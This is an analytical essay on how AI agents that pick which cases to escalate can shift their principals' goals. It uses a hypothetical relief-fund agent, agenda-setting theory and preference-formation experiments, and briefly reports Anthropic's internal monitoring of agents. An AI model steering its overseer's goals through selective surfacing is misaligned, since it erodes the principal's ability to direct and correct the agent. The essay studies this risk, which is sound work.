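# How AI agents shape their principals' goals by choosing which decisions to show them

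## Delegation and the decisions a principal sees

An AI agent is a software system that decides and acts on someone's behalf without waiting for instructions at each step. The person or organization it acts for is the principal, a term lawyers and economists have long used for anyone who delegates work to a representative. The principal sets the aim, and the agent does most of the work but brings a few decisions back for a human to make.

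The few decisions that an agent passes to its principal may change what she wants as well as collect her answers. People often find out what they want, or come to want something, by judging a particular case, and a principal who delegates judges only the cases that reach her. If the agent picks those cases, it influences what she ends up wanting, and so the goals it will later pursue for her. A more familiar worry is that software talks people into a purchase or a vote. A changed goal has wider effects, because it carries over into every later decision the agent makes in her name.

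Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, splits an agent into four parts: a goal specification, which may be incomplete and may change; a "policy generator" that works out what to do as the situation unfolds; a memory that persists between interactions; and an interface through which the agent observes and acts. The agent's authority comes from a principal, who supplies goals and oversight but does not direct each action. Older automation also ran without supervision, but a developer wrote its policy beforehand, and anyone could inspect that policy before switching the system on. An agent decides what to do while it runs, so its principal has no finished policy to read in advance and learns what the agent does largely by looking at some of its past or proposed actions.

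Her time limits how many of those things she can look at. As Foster points out, one supervisor can follow one agent in detail but not hundreds, so the agents need an escalation policy, which sets criteria for when to stop and ask a person. Foster describes this as a balance between the delay and drain on attention caused by interrupting and the risk that an agent allowed to go ahead will make errors nobody can undo or behave in ways the principal would not want. This balance leaves out how the escalated cases affect the supervisor's own goals.

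The volume of delegated work is already large in some places. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures for its own operations in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. One automated monitor checks every action before it runs and blocked about one in 47,000. Another checks transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those a week reach a person, or one in 2,000.

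These 50 transcripts are safety alarms, not questions about what Anthropic wants, and the staff who supervise agents also see other parts of the work. Still, the numbers give an idea of how little of that work may reach a person. The human share of the work at Anthropic is also shrinking. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" here means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly estimates that agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March, though both companies are measuring themselves.

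### The relief fund

In a hypothetical case, the director of a relief fund receives 1,000 grant applications a month and delegates them to an AI agent. Nine hundred are routine. Sixty come from applicants who urgently need help but are missing documents, such as a family that lost its house and its proof of address in a fire. Forty show signs of fraud, such as the same bank account number on several forms. The agent shows the director ten applications and decides the other 990 itself. Eight of the ten show signs of fraud, and the agent picks the other two at random from the 960 that do not.

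| Kind of application | In the month's pile | Share of the pile | Expected number among the ten shown | Share of what she sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 90% | 1.875 | 18.75% |
| Urgent need, missing papers | 60 | 6% | 0.125 | 1.25% |
| Signs of fraud | 40 | 4% | 8 | 80% |

Fraud makes up 4% of the applications the director's office receives but 80% of the ones she reads. In a year, she judges 96 suspicious applications and, on average, one or two in which a strict rule about documents would hurt an honest family in need.

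A conscientious manager might have set up the same arrangement. Fraud costs the fund money, it is natural to show a human the doubtful applications, and the two random draws give her some check on the work she would otherwise never see.

Each of the ten applications is a surfaced case, a decision that the agent puts before the principal instead of settling it alone. The surfacing rule is the procedure that determines which decisions she sees. It can be a written threshold, such as an instruction to send up the eight applications with the highest fraud scores, or something the agent picked up in training that no one wrote down. Foster allows that an agent may have to reason for itself about whether to escalate. In that case the rule is part of the agent's judgment, and the director could not look it up in the agent's settings.

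Choice architecture is the wider term for how options or cases reach a person, including which ones appear, in what order and in what words. The application from the family whose home burned down might arrive first on Monday morning or last on Friday afternoon. Its summary might truthfully begin "no proof of address" or "family of five in emergency housing".

The director's goal here is the set of standing weights, or the rule, by which she wants all the applications decided. It includes how much delay she would impose on honest applicants to stop one false claim, or how far urgent need excuses a missing document. "Pay them" is only a verdict on that family. But her answers can also act as rules if the agent remembers them. If she tells the agent in March to ask for a second proof of address whenever the bank details look odd, and the agent stores this and applies it in April without asking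 again, her answer has become a standing instruction that decides applications she will never read.

The last term to fix is steering, meaning a difference in the principal's later goals that is due to the surfacing rule. The definition involves a comparison. Write *g* for the director's goal at the start, *X* for the pile of applications and *R* for the surfacing rule, so that *R(X)* is the set of cases she sees. Her goal after judging them depends on where she began and on what she met: call it *f(g, R(X))*. Then rule *R* steers her, relative to some other rule *R′*, when

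*f(g, R(X)) ≠ f(g, R′(X))*.

To identify steering, we can compare two copies of the director in identical circumstances, with the same thousand applications. One sees the ten described above, while the other sees ten that the agent draws at random from the full thousand. Any difference after a year in how the two weigh speed against fraud is steering. If there is no difference, the rule has not steered one relative to the other, however lopsided the sample was. A fraud scandal in the newspapers would not count as steering, even if it changed what the director wants, because it would affect both copies.

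Under this definition, an agent can steer whatever its aims, and without anyone lying or being harmed. Steering might even leave the director with better goals than she had. The definition does not settle whether a given instance is manipulation, and philosophers' accounts of manipulation differ.

### Power over outcomes and power over wants

Voting researchers have long studied a related kind of power. Levine and Plott observed in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) that groups facing many alternatives usually narrow them down and then choose among the rest by a fixed procedure. Whoever sets that procedure can affect the result. They became interested in this because their large flying club was about to vote on the size and composition of its aircraft fleet. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) concluded that, within a range of circumstances,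 it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They added that nobody yet knew how wide that range is or exactly what principles explain the influence.

A textbook case shows how an agenda can have this effect. Suppose a club of three members must choose one of three fleets, A, B and C. The first member ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; the third ranks them C, A, B. The club votes between two of the fleets, then between the winner and the third.

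- If A meets B first, A wins by two votes to one and then loses to C.
- If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A.
- If A meets C first, C wins and then loses to B.

Whichever fleet enters the vote last wins, so the chair can get any of the three chosen without changing any member's ranking.

Members who foresee where an agenda leads can vote strategically, against their own rankings, to get a better outcome. Under the agenda that opens with A against B, sincere voting leads to C, the first member's worst outcome. If she votes for B in the opening round, even though she prefers A, B wins and then beats C, and she gets her second choice. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, describes earlier theory in which the person who sets the agenda has nearly dictatorial influence if everyone votes sincerely and considerably less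 if everyone votes strategically. That theory assumed amendment agendas, in which options meet in pairs as the fleets do above. Real committees and legislatures often use other types, and when the article includes every type that ordinary parliamentary practice allows, the agenda's influence grows again, even over strategic voters.

The relief fund's agent also has this kind of agenda power. By settling 990 applications on its own, it determines who gets money, and it may refuse a family whom the director would have paid. That would be a real loss by the director's own standards. If she came across the file, she could see that the decision went against what she wanted and say so. The voter who votes strategically to defend herself is in the same position, because she has a ranking and can check each move against it.

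Steering changes the principal's ranking itself. Suppose the director began the year thinking that need should usually outweigh missing documents, but thinks the reverse after seeing 96 suspicious files. When she now audits a refusal, she compares it with her present goal and finds no error. Steering can thus leave a principal satisfied with results she would once have objected to, whereas agenda power can leave her with results she does not want. The two can occur together, and a month's list of grants may not be enough to tell which of them produced it.

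### The argument

The case for thinking that agents influence goals in this way rests on five premises.

1. People partly learn or form their goals by judging concrete cases.
2. What they learn or form depends on which cases they meet, in what order and in what words.
3. When a principal delegates to an agent, the agent controls which cases she meets, and their order and wording.
4. No surfacing rule is neutral between goals.
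5. The effect does not need anyone to intend it.

An agent will therefore have some influence on what its principal wants even if it only decides what deserves her attention. This is true whatever rule it uses to choose what to show her, and however innocent its purpose.

The phrase "learn or form" in Premise 1 covers two accounts of preferences. The director may have had a view about missing documents before she met the burned-out family, and the case brought it to light. This is a discovered preference. Or she may have had no settled view, and judging the case helped to make one, which is a constructed preference. The argument holds on either account, but a skewed sample does different damage in each. If she discovers her preferences from unrepresentative cases, she may misread a view she already had. If she constructs them from such cases, there is no earlier view to misread, and it is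 much harder to say what the right result would have been.

Selection, order and wording are separate channels of influence, so premise 2 would still hold if one or even two of them turned out to have no effect. For instance, even if psychologists found that order effects (changes in judgment caused only by the order in which the same cases are presented) fade with experience, the choice of cases could still matter a great deal.

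Premise 3 is a claim about how people set systems up, so a different set-up can make it false. The director might insist on picking her ten applications herself, or ask an auditor to do it. At Anthropic, a monitoring system flags transcripts for review, rather than the agent whose work is being reviewed. These arrangements stop the working agent from choosing the cases, but a person or system still has to choose them, and the first two premises apply to that chooser too.

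If premise 4 were false and some surfacing rule favoured no goal over any other, principals could simply demand that rule. The obvious candidate is a purely random draw, so anyone who accepts the premise has to explain why showing the director ten random applications, nine of them routine on average, would also push the director towards some goals and away from others. If premise 5 is true, building agents with no wish to influence anyone is not enough. An inspector could establish that the agent only ever tried to save the director's time, and the agent might still have shifted the director's goals.

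Even if all five premises are true, the effect could be too small to matter, because the argument establishes only the direction of the influence, not its size. A director with twenty years in relief work has already judged thousands of applications, so ten more a month may hardly influence her, while someone new to the post has little else to go on. The effect also depends heavily on how often the agent turns the director's answers into standing instructions, since a slight shift in one answer then affects hundreds of applications.

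## Whether people discover or construct their goals when judging cases

The director of the relief fund might approve the grant for the family whose home burned down, and think from then on that urgent need outweighs a missing document. She may have discovered that preference or constructed it, and Premise 1 is consistent with either.

The idea of discovery comes from economics. Plott, who had earlier studied the flying club's agenda with Levine, named it the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). The hypothesis is that people have stable tastes. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig explain in *Preference Discovery* (2019) that, under this hypothesis, people may not know their tastes until they gain some experience, and may choose badly by their own standards until then. One of these three economists had assumed she would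 dislike celeriac, but liked it when she finally ate some. If the hypothesis is right, she already had the taste for it and had been missing out.

Psychologists developed the idea that people partly form their preferences by making judgments. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that people may choose option A over option B yet rate B higher on a scale. If they were looking up a ranking in their heads, they would give the same order both times. Slovic later argued that people do not have complete rankings before they are asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise his conclusion as being that people build preferences on the spot from whichever considerations seem relevant.

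A little notation makes the difference exact. On the discovery view, the director has a true goal, *g\**, which no case alters. What changes is her estimate of it, *ĝ*, and experience moves *ĝ* towards *g\**. On the construction view there is no *g\**, at least for some questions. She has only the weights she holds at the moment, *gₜ*, and judging a case *cₜ* turns them into new ones:

*gₜ₊₁ = h(gₜ, cₜ)*.

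If a person constructs her goal as she judges cases, the goal she settles on can depend on which cases she sees and in what order. The same person might discover her goal on one matter and construct it on another.

### A test that separates the two views

Watching a single director for a year to see whether her answers settle down would not help much. They could settle because she has learned what she wants, or because she has started treating her earlier decisions as precedents and following them.

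Two groups of directors would tell us more. Suppose researchers divide several hundred directors at random and give everyone the same 100 applications to judge. One group meets the fraud cases first and the other meets the hardship cases first, but by the end everyone has judged all 100. The researchers then ask both groups about a fresh set. If the directors were discovering goals they already had, and the applications were enough to reveal those goals, the sequence should no longer matter. Call the two sequences *s₁* and *s₂*. Each director would end up in the same place either way,

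*f(g, s₁) = f(g, s₂) = g\**,

and so the averages of the two groups should agree. They may differ halfway through, when the groups have seen different things, but the difference should then disappear. If judging the cases made the goals, the early cases can leave a mark that the later ones do not remove, and the groups may stay apart. Experiments that reverse the order of moral dilemmas about runaway trolleys follow a similar plan.

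A lasting difference between two groups' goals is hard to explain if people discover their goals. Convergence is weaker evidence for discovery, because two groups could have constructed the same goals from the same materials.

The test is also easily invalidated, because it works only if everyone really goes through every case and learns something from the cases. Delaney and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people repeated a type of choice between gambles that often leads to inconsistent answers. Repetition reduced the inconsistencies only when people also got feedback. A director who approves a grant and never hears whether the family was genuine gains little experience from that judgment. Delaney and colleagues mention donations to charity as something whose value people may be unable to assess directly even after they have "consumed" it.

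### Preferences that people never discover

Delaney and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants had preferences to discover, because the experimenters had set them in advance. In February 2018 they recruited 646 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to shop for imaginary food. Bread was on sale in every round and was worth 65 points a unit. Ten made-up fruits appeared at random, half of them in about 50 per cent of rounds and half in about 25 per cent. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points for a given participant, and the experimenters converted the points into money at the end. Economists call these induced values, because the experimenter creates the preference by paying for it.

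Participants did not know the fruits' true values at first and saw only a starting guess for each, which the software made by adding a random error to the true value. The error was up to 25 points either way for some participants and up to 49 for others. When a participant bought one unit of a fruit, its true value replaced the guess. All the fruits cost the same, the budget covered three or six units a round, and the game lasted ten or twenty rounds.

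If a fruit has a true value of 55 and a starting guess of 75, it looks better than bread, so a participant buys one, loses ten points and learns that the fruit is worse. If the true value is 75 and the starting guess is 55, the fruit looks worse than bread, and she may never buy it. In that case, she loses ten points on every unit of bread she buys instead and never finds out that the fruit was better.

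Many participants ended up in that position. Among those who played twenty rounds, 50.2 per cent had tried everything by the end, and 57.9 per cent had tried all the fruits that were worth more than bread. Among those who played ten, the figures were 15.9 and 25.9 per cent. Three-quarters of the twenty-round players tried nothing new in the last five rounds. This may have been reasonable, because trying an unfamiliar fruit means giving up a unit of something the shopper already knows is good, and the fewer rounds remain, the less she can use what she learns.

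As the game went on, participants corrected the guesses that were too high and left many of those that were too low. By the twentieth round, they undervalued the fruits they had never tried by about 15 points on average. Their losses were modest, since they were earning 95.4 per cent of the maximum, but bread was always available as a decent alternative. Delaney and colleagues expect larger losses with one-off decisions such as choosing a house or a job.

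The experiment cannot show whether people have true preferences in ordinary life, because the experimenters assigned the preferences. It does show how people can fail to discover preferences that they do have. Participants were less likely to learn a fruit's value if the fruit was rare, if the starting guess of its value was low, or if other attractive goods were on sale beside it. At the relief fund, the surfacing rule determines which cases the director rarely sees. Under the rule described earlier, she sees an urgent case with missing papers about once in eight months. Participants could at least see an unfamiliar fruit and decide against it, but the director does not see the applications that her agent settles.

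*A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) predicts that a person's choices will eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at their true preferences, because trying a new item always means giving up something else. The resulting loss shrinks over time but may never reach zero. A director who has given the same kind of answer for two years may therefore have learned what she wants, or she may have stopped seeing anything that could correct her.

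Two groups can therefore fail the convergence test indefinitely, even though every member has a true preference, if they start with different guesses about what they prefer and then choose not to try other things. Researchers who want to rule this out cannot let people choose their own experiences.

### Coherent arbitrariness

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments that come closer to testing whether the preference was there in the first place. The first involved 55 MBA students and six ordinary products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down whether she would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then stated the most she would pay. A random device determined whether a sale would go through, so the answers had consequences. Students whose numbers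 fell in the top fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, compared with about $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

A social security number is no reason to want a keyboard, but the students still ranked the products consistently. More than 95 per cent of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that a person has only a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle. A price outside the range is easy to accept or refuse, but almost anything can tip the decision on a price inside it. That decision then becomes a precedent. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary wine will pay at least that for the better one, so her later prices will look sensible even though they depend on a first decision that was tipped by chance.

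Ariely and colleagues then tested whether more experience would lead people to settle on their real values. They used annoying noises, which have no market price and which people can sample in full before pricing them. They played a 30-second scream to 132 people, mostly MIT students, and asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to listen to noises of various lengths, over nine rounds. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, and the difference did not shrink significantly over the rounds.

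This is close to the convergence test, but it is flawed because the two groups did not have the same experience. People heard a noise again only if they had asked for less than a randomly drawn price, so the 50-cent group heard an average of 2.8 noises during the nine rounds and the 10-cent group heard 4.5.

A later experiment with 44 students comes closer. It used three different noises, and students considered a hypothetical offer before pricing each one. One group got offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order, and the other got them in reverse. By the time they priced the third noise, all the students had considered all three offers.

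| Noise | Offer to the rising group | Offer to the falling group | Price asked, rising group | Price asked, falling group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10¢ | 90¢ | 33.5¢ | 72.8¢ | 39.3¢ |
| Second | 50¢ | 50¢ | 43.5¢ | 63.2¢ | 19.7¢ |
| Third | 90¢ | 10¢ | 45.3¢ | 63.1¢ | 17.8¢ |

The group that began with the high offer still asked for more at the end, even though its last offer was the lowest of the three. Ariely and colleagues take this as evidence that the first valuation influences later ones. That seems right, but the gap also shrank by more than half, and three prices are too few to show whether it would have kept shrinking.

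Bidding against other people did not remove the influence of a starting offer either. In one experiment, 53 students in groups of six to eight bid against each other for the chance to be paid to listen to noises. For a one-minute noise, students who had first considered an offer of 10 cents asked for 67 cents on average, and those who had first considered one dollar asked for $2.11. Bids within each group drew closer together over time, but the difference between groups with different starting offers remained. Similarly, if the director checked her judgment against colleagues who had all read the same ten applications, they might share her mistake and agree with her.

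The starting number changed how much of one thing people would exchange for another, but it had no detectable effect on how 90 students ranked a noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The effect on exchanges also occurred without money. At Berkeley, 59 people chose between listening to the scream and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

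This matters for goals because a goal such as the director's consists largely of exchange rates. She surely knows that fraud and delay are bad, but she may not know how many days' delay for honest families she would accept to stop one false claim, which is the kind of quantity that an arbitrary starting point moved.

People may sometimes not know whether they want something at all, let alone how much of one thing they would trade for another. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec describe three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

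These experiments tested people in a situation where they were likely to construct their preferences, since nobody has a considered position on what price to put on hearing a scream. The samples were also small and mostly students. An anchor gives people only a starting point, whereas a grant application also gives the director reasons. If she changes her weights after reading about the fire, she may be responding to something that matters. The experiments make it hard to believe that people always arrive with a complete set of weights, but they don't show how often a principal lacks one on the questions she cares about most.

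### Standards that change while people grade

People who assess the work of AI systems run into a related difficulty. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps software developers set up automatic checks on a language model's outputs. Nine industry practitioners used it on a model's outputs for 100 tweets. In most cases the model's task was to pick out the entities, such as companies, that each tweet mentioned. The practitioners listed criteria for a good output and graded a sample as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that agreed with their grades.

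The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to do some grading to work out what those criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the result criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a kind of bad output they had not thought of, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require it only for most entities. Another, who began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

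That remark sounds like discovery. The relaxed rule about proper nouns looks more like construction, since the practitioners moved their standard towards what the model happened to produce. One practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades, much as the students kept their prices consistent. But this evidence comes from nine people in sessions of about an hour, and Shankar and colleagues did not compare groups who saw different outputs. The study supports the part of premise 1 that both views share, that people's working standards change as they judge.

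Later work has used larger samples to test how well people can say what they want without judging cases. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One copy of the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received a person's 13 choices, while another received only the written instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74 per cent of the time and the agent with the instructions 71 per cent. An agent with no information about the person was right 65 per cent of the time.

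The three-point difference is small, but an agent given two of a person's past choices did as well as one given the person's written instructions, provided the choices came from the harder questions. With two easy choices, the agent reached only 68 per cent. Ellis and Huang also had the model write instructions from each person's choices, and those did about as well as the choices themselves. Much of the useful information could therefore be put into words, but people had not managed to do it. They also did not know which method suited them. When one agent had predicted their choices better than the other, they picked the better one 56 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

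The predictability of a person's choices is weak evidence for discovery, the view that those choices reveal a preference she already had but could not describe. In the experiments with noises, anyone who knew a student's price for ten seconds could have made a good guess at her price for sixty, although the starting offer had pushed both up or down. Similarly, an agent that learns from its principal's verdicts can become good at predicting her even if she had no goal before she gave them.

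Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared general statements with particular judgments on a larger scale. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants said how important they found seven attributes of an AI's responses, including factuality, safety and creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Length was not one of the seven attributes, but it had the strongest association with the ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

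Whether participants' stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how Chen and colleagues measured each attribute. They first used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases as a sign of safety. On average, people who said an attribute mattered more to them did not detectably reward its textual signs more. Chen and colleagues then measured each attribute by which models other participants had found strong on it, and this time they found a link. People who prioritized factuality, for example, tended to prefer models that others thought factual. Chen and colleagues added this comparison after writing their analysis plan, so the result needs confirmation, but it held up in a range of checks.

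People therefore do have some priorities before they judge any cases. The participants stated theirs before they saw a single response, and Chen and colleagues could still learn something about the ratings from them. But those priorities lacked detail, some of which came out later in written comments. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in later conversations, while their general priorities did not predict how much length mattered to them. Likewise, the director may be able to say on her first day that she cares about both need and honesty, but not what that implies for a smudged bank statement.

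### Answers with no preference behind them

Discovery and construction do not exhaust the possibilities, since a person may give an answer without having any preference on the matter. Ghafouri and colleagues raise this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their outputs. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view and responds because the task requires it. In the 1960s Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when researchers put the same political question to them months apart.
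- A *constructed preference* is one that the person puts together on the spot. It tells us something about what she cares about, but it may change with the context.
- A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the question. Two raters may disagree about which reply is more "helpful" only because one takes the word to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the person's real values or tastes, though it may be more or less firm.

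When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

A non-attitude does more damage when an agent records it than when a survey does. Suppose the agent asks the director whether applicants should submit bank statements as PDFs or as photographs. She has no view but says "PDFs" to get past the question, and the agent stores her answer as a standing instruction. Families who own a phone but no scanner now wait longer, for the sake of no goal that she already had or formed when asked.

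Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several signs of a genuine preference. The person gives the same answer at different times and under equivalent wordings, the answer predicts what she does, and it fits with her related attitudes. These are sensible checks for non-attitudes, and they would catch many preferences that people make up for the occasion and then forget, but not one that an early case created and the person kept. If the fire case made the director lenient in January and she is still lenient in June, however the agent phrases the question, she would pass these checks. To find out whether January's case was responsible, researchers would need to compare her with directors who began the year with different cases, as the convergence test does.

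### What steering means on each view

On the discovery view, steering produces error. The director has a true goal *g\**, and the surfacing rule leaves her estimate *ĝ* further from it than another rule would have. If she thinks she puts strict paperwork above need, but would think otherwise after meeting a few more families like the one from the fire, she is mistaken about herself. More experience of the right kind would correct the mistake and let her recognize that she had been wrong.

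On the construction view, the director may have no underlying goal that she could be wrong about. Of the two copies of the director, the one who spent a year reading suspicious applications has become strict and the one who read a random sample has become lenient, and there is no correct answer to compare them with. If the agent now shows the strict director some cases of hardship, she may soften, but those cases are another influence on her, no more a correction than the cases that made her strict. Anyone who objects to what the agent did will need a reason other than that it moved her away from what she really wanted.

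Between these extremes, people hold some goals firmly before they see any case. In the lottery experiment, the agent that had seen people's choices predicted 99 per cent of their decisions correctly when one option was clearly better. The MBA students ranked the two wines the same way whatever their social security numbers. The director will not knowingly pay for an invented fire or give her cousin a grant he does not qualify for, and no selection of ten applications is likely to change that. Like the price range in Ariely and colleagues' account, these commitments settle the easy cases but leave a gap in the middle where other things can influence her decision. To stop one false claim, she would not mind making every family wait a day, but she would never make them wait a year. For delays between a few days and a few weeks, she may have no fixed answer, and the cases she happens to see can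 lead her to one.

Experience should narrow that gap, but perhaps by less than one would hope. The students who let an arbitrary number influence their offers had presumably bought wine and chocolates before. A director with twenty years in relief work may be very sure which of two applications is stronger and still have no settled view of how much delay is acceptable to catch a fraud.

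## How the selection of cases changes the rule a person draws from them

The director of the relief fund reads ten applications a month, and what she can reasonably conclude from them depends on how they reached her.

If she takes them as typical, she will think that 80 per cent of applications show signs of fraud, when the true figure is 4 per cent. The usual statistical correction is to weight each application by the inverse of its chance of reaching her. The agent shows her 8 of the 40 suspicious applications, so each had a chance of 8/40, or one in five, and counts as five. It shows her 2 of the other 960, so each of those had a chance of 2/960, or one in 480, and counts as 480. Her estimate of the share of fraud is then

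*(8 × 5) / (8 × 5 + 2 × 480) = 40 / 1,000 = 4%*.

The correction works only if she knows those chances, or at least their ratio. Suppose she believes that a suspicious application is *k* times as likely to reach her as any other. Her estimate becomes

*8 / (8 + 2k)*.

If she ignores the selection, she is assuming that *k* is 1, and her estimate is 80 per cent. If she knows that the agent favours suspicious files and guesses that *k* is 10, her estimate falls to about 29 per cent, which is still seven times the true figure. The true value of *k* is 96, and few people would guess that high. If the surfacing rule is learned, the chance of a file being shown may also differ from file to file.

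A wrong estimate can change the rule she wants even if she cares about fraud and delay exactly as much as before. Suppose she is thinking of asking every applicant for a second proof of address, which would stop all the false claims but make honest families wait. Let *b* be the value she puts on stopping one false claim, *c* the cost she puts on delaying one honest family, and *p* the share of fraud. The extra demand is worth making when

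*pb > (1 − p)c*.

If *p* is 80 per cent, she should make the demand if she thinks a false claim is more than a quarter as bad as a delay. If *p* is 4 per cent, she should make it only if she thinks a false claim is more than 24 times as bad as a delay. The agent could correct this particular mistake by telling her the true share.

It is harder to make up for a kind of case that she never sees. The chance that neither of her two random draws comes from the 60 families in urgent need is

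*(900/960) × (899/959) ≈ 0.88*.

The director sees no urgent cases in 88 per cent of months. If every month's pile looks the same, about one director in five would go a whole year without seeing one. Weighting does not help much, because in most months the estimated share of urgent cases is still zero. When one does appear, it counts as 480 applications and the estimate jumps to 48 per cent. No single month's estimate is close to the true 6 per cent, although the estimates average out to it over many years.

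Even if the director knew the correct percentage, she could still miss a relevant consideration. The family whose proof of address burned with the house gives her a reason to excuse a missing document, and she might never think of that reason while reading forged bank statements. Giving more weight to the cases she has seen cannot add a consideration she has never encountered. Likewise, some of the practitioners whom Shankar and colleagues studied thought of a criterion only after seeing an output that called for it.

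### When someone else designs the experience

In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) model a consumer who learns her tastes from experiences that someone else designs. In each period, a provider such as a shop or a streaming platform offers her a bundle of goods. A bundle can also be a single product with several attributes, so a grant application with missing papers, odd bank details and urgent need could count as one.

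The consumer has a fixed list of tastes, *β*, with one number for each good, but she does not know the numbers. When she consumes the bundle *xₜ*, she gets the utility

*uₜ = α + xₜ·β + εₜ*,

where *α* is a baseline that she knows and *εₜ* is random noise. She estimates her tastes by ordinary least squares, which means that she picks the numbers that best fit everything she has experienced so far. Each new experience then changes her estimate in proportion to the surprise, *Δuₜ*, which is the utility she got minus the utility she expected:

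*β̂ₜ = β̂ₜ₋₁ + ωₜΔuₜ*.

The term *ωₜ* determines how much credit or blame each good gets for the surprise. It depends on which goods she has had together in the past, and this dependence gives the provider influence over what she learns.

One of the paper's examples has four goods in a line. The consumer has tried each good once alone, and has also had goods 1 and 2 together, 2 and 3 together, and 3 and 4 together. She now tries good 1 alone again and likes it one unit more than she expected. The formula raises her estimate of good 1 by 0.38, lowers good 2 by 0.15, raises good 3 by 0.06 and lowers good 4 by 0.03. The estimates for goods 3 and 4 change even though she has never had either of them with good 1. These changes make sense because if good 1 is better than she thought, she should give it more of the credit for the bundle it shared with good 2, and give good 2 less. She should then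 give good 3 more of the credit for its bundle with good 2, and good 4 less of the credit for its bundle with good 3.

A provider who knows the consumer's mistakes can use bundles to preserve them. Suppose two goods are each worth 1 to her, but she thinks one is worth 0.8 and the other 1.2. If the provider offers half a unit of each, she expects a utility of 1 from the bundle and gets 1 on average, so she has no reason to revise either estimate. If the provider puts slightly more of the undervalued good in the bundle, she is pleasantly surprised but may not be able to tell which good caused the surprise. Depending on which combinations she has had before, she may then raise her estimate of both goods, including the one she already overrated.

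Bundling can also help people learn. Della Lena and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Office. Many people bought it mainly for Word and then found that Excel and PowerPoint were more useful than they had thought. In their contrasting example, Microsoft supplied Internet Explorer with Windows, so people tended to judge the whole package and had less occasion to judge the browser.

When goods always come in the same proportions, the consumer cannot separate their values at all and has to treat them as one good. Della Lena and colleagues illustrated the model with data on films, treating actors as the goods and box-office earnings as the utility. Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint appeared in exactly the same films, so the data could not show how much each contributed.

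If almost every application the director sees with missing papers also has odd bank details, she cannot tell which of the two makes her want to refuse. She might come to distrust missing papers in themselves. Applications from honest families who have lost their documents would let her separate the two features, but the agent hardly ever shows her one.

In the paper's model, the consumer eventually learns her true tastes if and only if her experiences keep adding information about every good and every combination of goods. She fails to learn them if, for instance, the provider at some point stops including a good in any bundle. She learns fastest when the provider offers each good on its own and equally often. With *n* goods, *t* experiences of a standard size and noise of variance *σ²*, her total squared error is then *σ²n²/t* on average, and any bundling makes it larger.

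A provider can affect how fast a consumer learns without knowing anything about her tastes. She learns more slowly when offered the combination of goods she has had most often, because it mostly repeats what she knows, and faster when offered unfamiliar combinations. Neither policy is always more profitable. In one version of the model, a monopolist who expects customers to be disappointed keeps to the popular combinations, while one who expects them to be pleasantly surprised departs from them. An agent that sends up the same profile of suspicious application every month is following something close to the policy of repeating familiar combinations, whatever its reasons.

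This is a theory, and Della Lena and colleagues say they do not offer the film data as evidence for it. It also assumes the discovery view, since *β* never changes. Its consumer is a much better statistician than most people. If the provider fixes the bundles in advance, her estimates are right on average. A narrow range of experience then leaves her uncertain about the goods she has rarely tried, but it does not systematically mislead her. She would not make the director's mistake of taking ten files as typical.

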